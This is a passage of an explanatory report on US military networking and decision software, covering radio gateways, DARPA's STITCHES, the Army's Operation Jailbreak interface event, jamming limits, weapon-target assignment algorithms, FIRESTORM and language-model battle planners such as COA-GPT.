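A gateway receives messages from one kind of radio, converts them and rebroadcasts them for another. The Air Force flies one on its E-11 aircraft. In a 2025 exercise, F-35 fighters used a newer gateway to pass targeting information to artillery on the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gateways are fairly quick to install because the old radios can stay in place. But Hoehn warned that a gateway may not rebroadcast in the most advanced and best-protected waveform (the form in which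 a radio sends its signal). A message that a fighter sends in a waveform that is hard to jam could therefore leave the gateway in one that is easy to jam. If an enemy shoots down the gateway aircraft, the units that relied on it lose contact.

The Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS) was meant to make such translation unnecessary. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon set out to replace 25 to 30 families of radios with radios that ran on software, so that engineers could add a waveform much as people add an app to a phone. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, cancelled the program in 2011. By then it had cost about $15 billion and needed another $13 billion.

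Much of the trouble was physical, because JTRS's main networking waveform needed a lot of memory and processing power. This used electricity and produced heat, and protecting the electronics from the heat added size and weight. In 2005 GAO found that the radio for vehicles and helicopters exceeded the helicopters' limits by as much as 80%. Its projected range was three kilometres instead of the required 10, so a message crossing 30 kilometres would have needed 10 hops instead of three.

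Older radios added to JTRS's problems. One report suggested that JTRS could receive their signals but that they could not receive signals from JTRS. The Army considered using 19 waveforms to solve this, which would have required still more memory and power. JADC2 does not depend on a universal radio, so it need not fail in the same way, but JTRS shows how expensive it can be to require one device to work with everything. Hoehn saw a similar top-down approach in a newer Pentagon effort called Fully Networked Command, Control and Communications.

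Common data standards specify how messages are written without changing the radios. One hundred systems make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, far too many for engineers to write a converter for each. If everyone agrees on one format, 100 converters are enough. But Jones (2019), in *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, argued that this approach suits stable technology, while military systems keep changing to meet new threats and so diverge from any standard. Engineers may then have to write converters between two versions of the same standard. Shaw added that agreeing on a standard takes time, which holds back new technology.

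The Army is nevertheless pursuing shared interfaces. In May 2026 it began Operation Jailbreak, a three-week event in Colorado with about 600 participants and more than 50 companies, according to ExecutiveGov. They worked on application programming interfaces (APIs), which are agreed ways for one program to request data from another. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Army pushes open-API architecture in Fort Carson hackathon* that the participants were connecting more than 70 Army capabilities.

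The war with Iran had made the work urgent, because the Army had rushed tens of thousands of new drone interceptors into the field and needed to connect them. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wanted most of the updates to reach Central Command within 30 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026). By 1 June the Army had sent the first updates to troops in the Middle East, its chief technology officer said in the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* (2026).

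That speed suggests that closed company interfaces caused much of the incompatibility, since a month is too short to redesign a radio. It does not show how well the new connections work in combat. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Advances Interoperability, Industry Partnerships* reported that Brigadier General Jack Taylor said at a later conference "gone are the days of proprietary black boxes", but that another official there expected a further Jailbreak event for intelligence systems.

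### STITCHES, software that writes the converters

DARPA developed STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems) so that organisations could exchange data between their systems without all agreeing on a common standard. Each organisation needs to agree with only one neighbour.

The three organisations in Shaw's briefing, here labelled A, B and C, each record locations in their own way. A and B write exact rules for converting between their formats, and B and C do the same. Software can then convert from A's format to C's by way of B's, even if A and C have never discussed it. If a British company that uses Britain's national grid then joins, it can exchange positions with all three after writing rules with A alone.

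*Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES* (Garza and Quadri, 2024) describes how STITCHES stores the formats and rules as a graph. Each format is a point, and each conversion rule is a line between points. When an engineer asks to connect two systems, the software finds a path between them, joins the rules along that path, and generates a program that applies them. Because the software can join rules in this way, as few as 99 two-way links can connect 100 systems.

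A chain of conversions might be slower than a direct conversion, so DARPA compared the two. Shaw reported a test in which radar messages went to several tracking programs that each expected a different format. When every field had to change, the chain handled 963 megabits per second in C++, and the direct conversion handled 898. In Java, the chain was about 9% slower than the direct conversion. The delays were about two milliseconds or less. Tactical radios usually carry far less data per second, so conversion is unlikely to be the slowest step.

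In an Air Force demonstration in 2020, a commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. A decision aid recommended which forces to use. Software sent the commander's choice to a tracking and fire control system, which scrambled fighters with automatic messages over Link 16, a military data link. STITCHES connected these systems without hardware upgrades, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020). DARPA was describing its own product and gave no error rates. Deloitte reported from interviews in 2022 that STITCHES had since gone into operational use, linking a radar warning receiver to an air-launched munition by radio so that the munition could receive updates in flight.

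Organisation proved a bigger obstacle than the technology. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *ACK, STITCHES And The Air Force’s Networking Hopes* (2021) that the main barriers to fielding the tools were bureaucratic. Grayson, a DARPA official, told FedScoop that STITCHES "falls in the seams" between the offices that each manage one system, and that the military needed "geek squads" to run it. The Air Force still pays for the development of STITCHES, and in September 2025 it awarded a contract worth up to $17.7 million that runs until 2030, according to Federal Compass' *FA87502590003*. The Pentagon wants far more for common command software, over $2 billion in a single year.

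STITCHES is also hard to use, because engineers must write the rules in a specialised programming language. Garza and Quadri tried having language models write them. Given two examples, a model produced a rule that multiplied the wrong quantity by pi. When it could look up existing rules, it reproduced them well but did badly on an unfamiliar conversion. Coding models have improved a lot since 2024, so writing the rules is probably a much smaller obstacle now.

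Choosing what a rule should mean is harder to automate. Converting metres to feet has one right answer, but if an Army system labels a truck "suspect" and a Navy system offers only "neutral" and "hostile", somebody has to choose between them, and choosing "hostile" may get the truck attacked. Chains can also lose detail. If B's format rounds positions to the nearest 100 metres, C receives a rough position even when A's was accurate to a metre.

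### Jamming, bandwidth and delay

Even perfectly compatible systems need a working link to exchange data. Hoehn describes a trade-off in radio design, in which giving priority to a link's data capacity, low delay or resistance to disruption can weaken the others.

Shannon's formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives the most data a radio channel can reliably carry, where C is bits per second, B is the channel's width in hertz, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. If a drone has a channel one megahertz wide and its signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, it can send up to four megabits per second. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times stronger, the limit falls to about 0.2 megabits per second. To get anything through, the radio has to send each bit more slowly or with more repetition.

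A 10-megabyte photograph would take 20 seconds on the clear channel and almost seven minutes on the jammed one. Live video at three megabits per second would not get through the jamming. But Shaw's briefing shows that a time, a latitude and a longitude fit in 160 bits, which take less than a thousandth of a second even on the jammed channel.

This is the main case for local processing. If software on the drone finds the truck, the drone can send the truck's position instead of the photograph. But then nobody at headquarters can check the detection. As a compromise, the drone could send the position with a small picture cropped to the truck. A 20-kilobyte picture would take 0.8 seconds to send.

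Satellites can reach units beyond the horizon, but they add delay. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the Earth and back down. That delay doesn't matter to a general moving a brigade, but a missile at 1,000 metres per second travels about 240 metres in that time, so a ship steering an interceptor would have to correct for it. Satellites in low orbits cause much less delay.

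If the link fails completely, a rocket battery with delegated authority and its own short-range link to a drone can keep attacking launchers, but its information about everything else goes out of date. A friendly patrol that was two kilometres from the truck when the link failed could, walking at five kilometres an hour, reach it in 24 minutes. A careful commander would therefore set the permission to expire after a few minutes without contact, or limit it to areas where no friendly forces can be.

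Forces can also change their signals to avoid jamming. The Mitchell Institute's *Speed Is Life* (2021) criticised the Air Force for relying on "fixed and predictable" data links and updating software centrally, and argued that units must be able to reprogram their own systems. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Air Force has since become faster at testing and deploying new waveforms.

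In 2021 the defence analysts Bryan Clark and Dan Patt published "JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War". Hoehn cites the article for its doubts about whether JADC2 was affordable and technically mature, and whether any network could reliably connect sensors to weapons under heavy electronic attack. The last doubt is serious because Chinese doctrine treats an opponent's network as a main target. In a later study with Timothy Walton, Clark and Patt wanted more of the money spent on changing how commanders make decisions. Hoehn associates that approach with tools like STITCHES, which can assemble a network for a particular task.

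One reply is that the Pentagon, in its 2022 strategy, already expected links to fail and told commanders to train for it. Another is that a poor network can still be useful. If the jammed channel works for only one second in every 10, it can carry more than 1,000 position reports in that second. A network that China could disrupt might also work well against a weaker enemy. These replies are much stronger for a system in which units exchange short messages and can fight alone than for one in which a distant headquarters has to see live video before anyone may fire.

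### Secrecy, allies and GAO's audit

Some data never reach the network because nobody has permission to send them. GAO investigated such obstacles for its April 2025 review of CJADC2, which covered how the Pentagon defined and tracked the effort and how well placed it was to improve data sharing. Over more than two years, GAO's auditors examined public and classified documents and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands.

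Without a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Air Force officials and some combatant command officials said the planning documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

Over-restrictive classification was another major obstacle. Data on command and control are often highly secret because they show where forces are, or could reveal how spies obtained them. Once an official has marked information as off-limits to foreigners, removing the mark can be difficult even when others agree that sharing would serve US interests. Officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom carried this mark. The leaders of the CJADC2 effort said they lacked the authority to fix such problems, and officials knew of nobody working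 on a solution.

Even if the United States has agreed to share data with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort* (2025) found that the Pentagon was sharing secrets with allies over separate networks instead of one integrated one. The planned remedy is to protect each piece of data with its own tags, so that a network could show a file to one ally and hide it from another, but the Pentagon still had to set standards for those tags. During the evaluation, it approved a process for assessing the risks. It agreed to the remaining recommendations but had not completed them.

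Successful experiments did not spread widely either. Central Command's planners used to combine battle plans and supply information by hand in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's AI office joined two data systems, the planners could see immediately where a plan might run into supply problems. GAO found that other units often did not hear of such lessons and risked spending time on problems others had already solved. Some officials also worried about becoming locked in to one contractor's AI software.

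GAO recommended that the Pentagon create the missing framework, share lessons from experiments and operations, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, arguing that its existing process for reviewing related programmes together would provide the necessary information. GAO accepted that this could largely work, but the Pentagon had not yet fully applied the process to CJADC2. As of July 2026, GAO had not confirmed any action on the recommendations.

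By August 2025, an Air Force office had delivered the core software of its battle network to major commands, its leader said (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force office deploying C2 digital infrastructure 'earned' new set of tasks*). That October, the office was due to take over a network that connects forces from every service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cloud-Based Command and Control*. These changes put more of the work under one manager, but they do not provide the measure of progress that GAO wanted.

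In October, *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises suggest the Army and its Pacific partners are getting closer to seeing their data on a single screen. A month later, *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported that many Army units are not built to use it. A unit whose two analysts can each check 30 tracks an hour gains little from receiving 1,000 unless software sorts them.

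## Matching forces to targets by algorithm

Once a display shows where the targets are, a commander still has to decide which unit should deal with each one. Pentagon officials have often compared JADC2 to Uber to explain how it would help. In September 2019 Preston Dunlap, the chief architect of the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, told a conference that Uber's algorithms match "the right person to the right car". He wanted aircraft, satellites, submarines and tanks to reach the right target within seconds in much the same way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Want to Understand MDC2?* (2019). Four months later the Air Force's top general said one of Uber's designers was helping build the service's new data network, according to Roza's *The Air Force is using Uber-like technology* (2020).

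Uber's algorithm weighs distance, travel time and the number of passengers, among other things. Hoehn described a military version that would find the best platform to attack a given target, or the unit best able to meet a new threat. The military problem is much harder to solve because a rider needs only one car, whereas a commander may want to send three missiles at one target and none at another.

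### The weapon-target assignment problem

Mathematicians have worked on the military version since the 1950s. They call it the weapon-target assignment problem, and it asks how to divide limited weapons among targets to get the best total result. In the standard form, which Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) set out in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

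Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter j stands for a target and i for a type of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of target j. The kill probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives it. The number of weapons of type i sent to target j is xᵢⱼ, which must be a whole number, and a commander cannot send more of any type than they have. Π multiplies the survival chances for all the weapons sent to a target, and Σ adds up the results for all the targets. The total is the enemy value expected to survive the attack.

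Suppose target A is a missile launcher worth 10 points and target B is a radar worth 6. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. A commander who fires both weapons can assign them in four ways.

| Assignment | Value left at A | Value left at B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to A, 2 to B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6.2 |
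| 1 to B, 2 to A | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Both to A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Both to B | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.26 | 11.26 |

The best single pairing is weapon 1 against the launcher (A), which removes 8 points. Choosing that pairing first leaves weapon 2 for the radar (B), and 6.2 points of target value survive. Swapping the weapons leaves only 5.8, because weapon 2 is nearly as good as weapon 1 against the launcher but much worse against the radar.

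This answer depends on B being worth 6. If B is worth 4.5, sending weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B is best, leaving 5.15 points against 5.35 for the reverse assignment. The two are equal when B is worth 5, and if B is worth less than 4, both weapons should go to A. No sensor can measure these values. An air commander whose pilots must fly past the radar might value it at 9, while an admiral whose ships are within the launcher's range might value the radar at 3. The same software would give them different plans, each correct for the values entered.

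The best assignment also depends on the kill probabilities. If weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, weapon 1 should go to A even when B is worth 6. Uber can correct its travel-time estimates against a huge number of completed trips, but an army may have only a few dozen test firings of a new missile, few of them against a target that tried to evade or defend itself. An error in a close case does little harm by the formula's measure, since the best and second-best plans in the table differ by 0.4 points out of 16. A larger error could do much more harm.

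People also decide what to optimise. With B worth 4.5, the plan that leaves the least expected value has a 24% chance of destroying both targets, while the reverse plan has a 42% chance. If A and B were missiles heading for a ship that could not survive a single hit, the crew would want the reverse plan. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues compared three aims for a defender: stopping every threat as soon as possible, having the best chance of stopping them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. They recommended one firing rule for the first two aims and another for the third.

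### Why large problems are hard

If each weapon can be assigned to any target, two weapons and two targets give four possible assignments, few enough to check by hand. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20^20, or about 10^26. A computer that checked a billion every second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

Some methods avoid checking every assignment, but Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to stay fast on every case as the number of weapons and targets grows. A method that did would also provide a fast way to solve many other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

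Some versions of the problem are much easier. If all the weapons are identical, the commander can get the best result by sending each one where it removes the most remaining value. If each target can receive only one weapon, the problem closely resembles Uber's, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the problem's size. For 1,000 weapons and 1,000 targets, that is roughly a billion steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. However, *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the algorithm needs all the data in one place, or identical copies at every interceptor. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) reports that if the number of targets is fixed, an efficient method can get as close to the optimum as the user likes.

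Exact methods for the general problem rule out many assignments at once. Once the software has found the plan that leaves 5.8 points, it can reject every plan that sends nothing to A, because those plans leave at least A's 10 points, whatever happens at B. With hundreds of weapons, one such comparison can eliminate an enormous number of plans. This approach is called branch and bound because the software splits the plans into branches and calculates a limit on how good any plan in each branch could be.

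Algorithms for assigning weapons to targets have improved fast. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods found the best answer for up to 80 of each, and almost the best for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. By 2025 a laptop could handle 10,000 of each, as Bertsimas and Paskov showed in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*. Calculation is therefore unlikely to delay a commander planning a single volley with known values and probabilities, though getting the right numbers into the computer is harder.

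### Greedy choices and auctions

A greedy method takes the best remaining pairing at each step, as in the plan that left 6.2 points. It is quick and simple, and it usually does well because weapons have diminishing returns. Weapon 2 removes 6 points from A by itself, but only 1.2 if weapon 1 is already attacking A. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) reviews the mathematics of problems with diminishing returns. For assignments like this one, a greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible gain. In the example it removes 9.8 points, or 96% of the 10.2 that the best plan removes.

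If the best plan against a missile attack would stop 90% of the threat, a greedy method is guaranteed to stop only 45%, and a ship's crew might not survive the rest. Greedy methods typically do far better than this minimum, but they aren't guaranteed to.

A central computer that makes the assignments is also a target, and units reveal their positions when they transmit data to it by radio. An auction can spread the work among the units. In one such method, which Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distributed Marginal Return*, each unit knows its own weapons, a shared list of targets and their values, and the assignments agreed so far. The units then go through these steps:

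1. Each unit calculates how much surviving value it could remove by sending each of its weapons to each target.
2. The units exchange these figures as bids.
3. Every unit sorts the bids, accepts the largest, and deletes any other bid that uses the same weapon or affects the same target. It then accepts the largest bid left, and so on.
4. The units recalculate and start another round, until no change to a single weapon would help.

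All the units have the same bids and apply the same rule, so they arrive at the same plan without a central computer. After accepting a bid on a target, they delete the other bids on it, because those were calculated as if no other weapon would be added there. The paper proves that the total gain is the sum of the gains from the accepted bids.

In the example, weapon 1 bids 8 for A and 4.2 for B, and weapon 2 bids 6 for A and 1.8 for B. The units accept the bid of 8, delete the bids of 6 and 4.2, and then accept the bid of 1.8. This leaves 6.2 points, the same as the greedy method. Further rounds do not help, because moving either weapon alone would leave more points. Reaching 5.8 would require both weapons to switch targets at once, which no unit can bid for.

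Such traps seem to be rare or to do little harm. Mammadov and colleagues ran 100 small random problems, with two to five targets and at most nine weapons, and checked every possible assignment to find the true optimum. The auction's median result nearly matched that optimum after one or two rounds. In larger problems the auction beat two earlier methods, though one of these could send only one weapon to each target and so was at a disadvantage. The simulation also gave units exact kill probabilities, which real units would not have.

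Jamming is a more serious weakness because the units wait for bids from everyone before they accept any. One unit with a dead radio could hold up all the others unless they had a rule for going ahead without it. Smaller groups would reduce this risk. *The Impact of Information in Greedy Submodular Maximization* (2018) found that when information sharing has to be limited, the best design is to divide the units into equal groups and let each group run the greedy method separately. Two groups might then attack the same target, but neither would have to wait for the other.

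### Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs

DARPA applied the idea of a market to real forces in its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) programme. A kill web is a kill chain with interchangeable parts. For example, if the enemy shoots down the aircraft tracking a target, a satellite or a ship takes over and the rest of the chain continues.

DARPA's *ACK* explains that the programme adapted software from online commerce. Commanders who need help are consumers, units that could provide it are suppliers, and software called a "virtual liaison" connects them. For example, a ship's captain might ask for something to blind a coastal radar for 10 minutes that afternoon. A squadron could offer a jamming aircraft, an Army battery could offer rockets, and a cyber unit could offer to shut the radar down without revealing how. Being able to withhold the method matters because units often keep their best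 capabilities secret from other parts of their own military.

C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020) reports that Tim Grayson, then the head of the DARPA office in charge, told a conference in June 2020 that ACK would identify a "good enough" capability. This is a sensible aim when time is short. A commander should usually choose a plan available now that leaves 6.2 points over one available in five minutes that leaves 5.8, because the launcher may have driven away by then.

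In the Air Force's 2020 demonstration against cruise missiles, the decision aid ACK analysed thousands of options before recommending a "play", a combination of forces and a way of directing them. DARPA called ACK's role critical but did not compare its recommendations with those of an experienced staff, so the demonstration showed that the software could quickly produce a workable plan, but not whether the plan was good. In August 2021 BAE Systems announced a $6.5 million contract for a second phase. Its software had already followed planned tasks during a live exercise and updated the plans in real time, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work*.

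### FIRESTORM and the 20-second claim

The best-known figure for automated matching comes from an Army system, FIRESTORM (Fires Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations). The Army tested it in September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, during the first Project Convergence.

In one demonstration, satellites photographed the desert and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where an AI system called Prometheus picked out targets. FIRESTORM then recommended a long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. FIRESTORM also kept two units from firing at the same target by mistake, which usually took a telephone call to prevent, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test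 of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020).

Army officials said that the new systems had cut the process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Accounts from the time differ on what that process was:

- C4ISRNET defined it as the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage. The result depended on the quality of the network and the number of links the data had to cross.
- General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, spoke of the time from satellite detection to shots fired. He said before the main demonstrations that the Army had "some success" in doing this in under 20 seconds, Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reported.
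- The U.S. Army (2020) gave a figure of 32 seconds, down from almost 20 minutes, for relaying information back to the soldier.
- Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020) described a demonstration that ran from a satellite spotting a target to soldiers firing a howitzer, with a commander's approval in between. It took less than a minute.

The Army had also set itself a goal of under 20 seconds. Murray said beforehand that the teams would try to see and hit targets in that time, according to Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. They could not literally have hit a distant target that quickly, because a shell that averages 500 metres per second takes 80 seconds to travel 40 kilometres. If this flight time is added to both figures, the process falls from 1,280 seconds to 100, which makes it about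 13 times as fast instead of 60. That is still a big improvement, and it could decide whether a mobile launcher escapes.

The figure is weak evidence of how good the matching was. The planned format was two sensors, two shooters and two targets, the same size as the worked example. Most of the saving probably came from computers passing data directly, without people retyping it or making telephone calls. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the event, said FIRESTORM paired targets with the best shooter as sensors identified them. If it handled each target separately, it would have given weapon 1 to A whenever A appeared first, leaving B with whatever remained.

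The demonstrations took place under favourable conditions, with mock targets and a network built for the event. Even so, some shots missed, and Roque reported in *Lessons learned* (2020) that several misfires raised questions about the network. Coffman said the network would not be "sufficient to scale" and that passing data from satellites to weapons had taken "weeks of hard coding", according to Lacdan's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (2020). In 2020 it seemed ordinary units might wait a decade for such a tool, but the Maven Smart System, which also ranks weapons for each target, reached the combatant commands much sooner.

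### Where the comparison with Uber fails

Ride-hailing passengers give their real location because they want drivers to find them, whereas an enemy hides, moves and sets up decoys. Suppose a defender has 10 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and faces five missiles. With two interceptors for each missile, on average 0.2 missiles get through. If the enemy adds five cheap decoys that look the same on radar, the defender has only one interceptor for each object. On average, one real missile then gets through, five times as many as before, even though the algorithm has divided the interceptors as well as anyone could with the same information.

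An enemy who learns how the software sets its values can do more damage. If the software ranks command posts highly and recognises them by their radio traffic, a few transmitters in empty tents might draw missiles away from real targets. A simple rule may be safer than one that depends on detailed estimates. Chen and colleagues found that spreading interceptors evenly among the surviving threats works well even though it ignores how hard each one is to stop, and that it is the best possible policy when the threats are equally hard. They recommend it particularly when the defender doesn't know the difficulties precisely. It would not help distinguish missiles from decoys.

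Munitions also differ from Uber cars because each can be used only once, and a replacement may take months or years to arrive. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) deals with this by treating the cost of the weapons as a second objective. The software can then show the commander a range of plans, in which using fewer weapons always means leaving more enemy value intact. In the worked example, the best plan with only one weapon sends weapon 1 to A and leaves 8 points. Keeping weapon 2 in reserve therefore leaves 2.2 more points than firing it. That is worth doing only if the weapon would achieve more than 2.2 points later, which someone has to estimate by guessing what the enemy will do.

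A defender with enough time can save ammunition by firing one interceptor and checking the result before firing again. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, firing two at once gives a 91% chance of success and uses two interceptors. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same 91% chance but uses 1.3 interceptors on average. A faster missile may not leave enough time for a second shot, so time pressure can increase ammunition use as well as shorten the time for decisions. The model in Chen and colleagues' paper allows for checking after each round but requires the defender to fire its full quota of shots every round, so it cannot be used to determine how many interceptors to keep for another attack.

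Uber can also compare trips by their monetary value, but armed forces have no common unit for comparing a destroyed radar, a delayed rescue and a missile that took two years to build. The standard formula leaves out civilians. If a launcher is parked beside a school, a programmer can forbid any attack on it or add a penalty for the expected deaths, but somebody has to choose between these rules and set the size of any penalty. The formula also values each target separately, though destroying a radar may be worth little unless it prepares for an air raid the next day. Software for multi-step plans has to account for such connections.

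A market makes the problem of values worse if the people who want help also set the values. With B worth 4.5 points, weapon 1 goes to A. A commander threatened by B can get the better weapon by claiming that B is worth 6. If every commander does this, the values no longer indicate which targets matter most. A higher headquarters could set all the values itself, or give each commander a fixed number of points to divide among their requests, so that exaggerating one leaves fewer points for the others. But with a fixed number of points, a unit that faced many serious threats at once would run short when it most needed help.

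Units also answer to different commanders. DARPA named this as one of the main difficulties for ACK, since each domain has its own authorities and missions, and it is hard to weigh a new task against those a unit already has. Suppose the best weapon against a launcher threatening an Army brigade is on a destroyer guarding an aircraft carrier. Software can recommend the destroyer in a second, but the admiral may refuse to give up missiles that protect 5,000 sailors. Hoehn reported that analysts were asking who would decide in such cases, because commanders have traditionally delegated authority within each domain. The combatant commander has authority over both the brigade and the destroyer but cannot settle a dispute every few seconds, and so would have to decide in advance how many missiles the destroyer must keep and who may order it to fire the rest.

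## Generating battle plans with AI

Once software has paired a jet with a missile launcher, someone still has to plan the jet's route, protection, refueling point and arrival time. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software that drafts these courses of action. In one experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of the plans from military personnel, who also took far longer. But the software handled only a small part of planning, and people can take much longer to check such plans than the software takes to generate them.

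### From a pairing to a plan

Suppose the launcher is 600 kilometres away and the direct route crosses an area that enemy air-defence missiles can reach. The jet flies at 900 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 1,500 kilometres. The direct route takes 40 minutes and requires no refuelling, but another aircraft has to jam the enemy's radar. If the jamming lasts 10 minutes and the jet needs eight to cross the area, it must enter no more than two minutes after the jamming starts. The jamming has to be repeated for the flight home. A detour avoids the missiles but adds 300 kilometres each way, so the jet takes an hour to arrive and needs a tanker for the 1,800-kilometre round trip.

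The weapon-target formula does not distinguish between these plans, because the same jet attacks the same launcher in both. The choice depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve and which risks to accept. If the fleet will come within the launcher's range in 50 minutes, only the direct route is fast enough. If the commander mainly wants to avoid losing aircraft, the detour is better, unless another strike needs the tanker.

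The number of possible plans grows quickly. With three routes, four jammers, two tankers and 12 departure times, there are 288 versions of one strike. Five such strikes have about two trillion combinations, and a planner cannot treat each strike separately when they compete for the same tankers. In Henley's Air Force press release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the service's team behind the experiments, described a bomber that could approach from several directions, each needing different support. He argued that software can explore many such paths and keep options open as a battle develops.

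To decide what to automate, the Air Force first broke command and control into 52 separate decisions. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, whose team worked on this, told FedScoop that no technology would help if the military did not understand how it makes a decision. The resulting Transformational Model for Decision Advantage has four parts, one of which is battle management, with 13 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes three that follow one another:

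- "Perceive actionable entity" settles what to do about an object. For example, a crew decides that it may and should attack the launcher.
- "Match effectors" settles which weapon or other capability to use, such as the jet.
- "Generate battle courses of action" adds the route, the jammer, the tanker and the timing.

The Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) lists battle planning as another of the four parts, with 12 decisions. A tool that does well at the third decision has therefore planned only a strike rather than a campaign.

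### How software drafts a course of action

In the Air Force's third experiment, people and software both started from about 20 pages of documents. These included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would succeed against a given target. A planning tool can turn such a packet into a ranked list in four steps:

1. It converts the packet into data. The jet's range becomes a number, and an order to stay away from civilian airliners becomes a forbidden area on the map.
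2. It generates candidate plans.
3. It rejects plans that break a firm limit, such as a route longer than the jet's fuel allows.
4. It scores the remaining plans and ranks them, ideally with a short reason for each.

An optimiser, a program that searches for the option with the best score, can handle the last three steps. Its weakness is that someone must express the commander's intent as numbers, and a request for "moderate risk" doesn't specify how much delay to accept for a safer route. Suppose the direct route takes 40 minutes with a 10% risk of losing the jet, and the detour takes 60 minutes with a 2% risk. If the score counts each percentage point of risk as two minutes of delay, the direct route scores 60 and the detour 64, so the optimiser picks the direct route, which has the lower score. If each point counts as three minutes, the direct route scores 70 and the detour 66, so it picks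 the detour.

A language model can read the packet and propose a plan without anyone writing a formula. This helps with unusual problems, such as protecting a ship that has lost power and is drifting. But the model may write a convincing plan in which a jet runs out of fuel. It therefore makes sense to have a language model read the documents and explain the options, and have conventional software calculate fuel, distance and time.

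Specialised software may also be better than language models at tactics. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reported that when a German project simulated battles between fleets of uncrewed vessels, tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early language-model planner from the Army Research Laboratory, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 models with short extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit and its position. The model had to give each friendly unit one of two orders: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It also had to explain why the plan would work. A user could then ask for changes in plain English.

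Researchers tested COA-GPT's battle plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. A side earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed or sent back across a bridge. COA-GPT wrote a plan within seconds, whereas the best earlier AI system had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, COA-GPT's best version scored 3.4% less on average than an expert human player.

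That feedback contained much of the plan. Every version received the same two instructions, and the second specified which unit should hold one bridge and how to divide the others to attack the enemy's artillery. The result therefore partly shows that the model could turn a person's idea into orders.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the human or the other AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that this was because it gave all its orders at the start, while the others could react during the battle. The score partly hides such losses, because destroying three more enemy units offsets losing three more friendly ones. The enemy also followed a fixed script, so the test did not show how the plans would fare against an opponent who adapts. Today's language models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably write better plans, but confirming this would require a better test.

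### The DASH experiments of 2025

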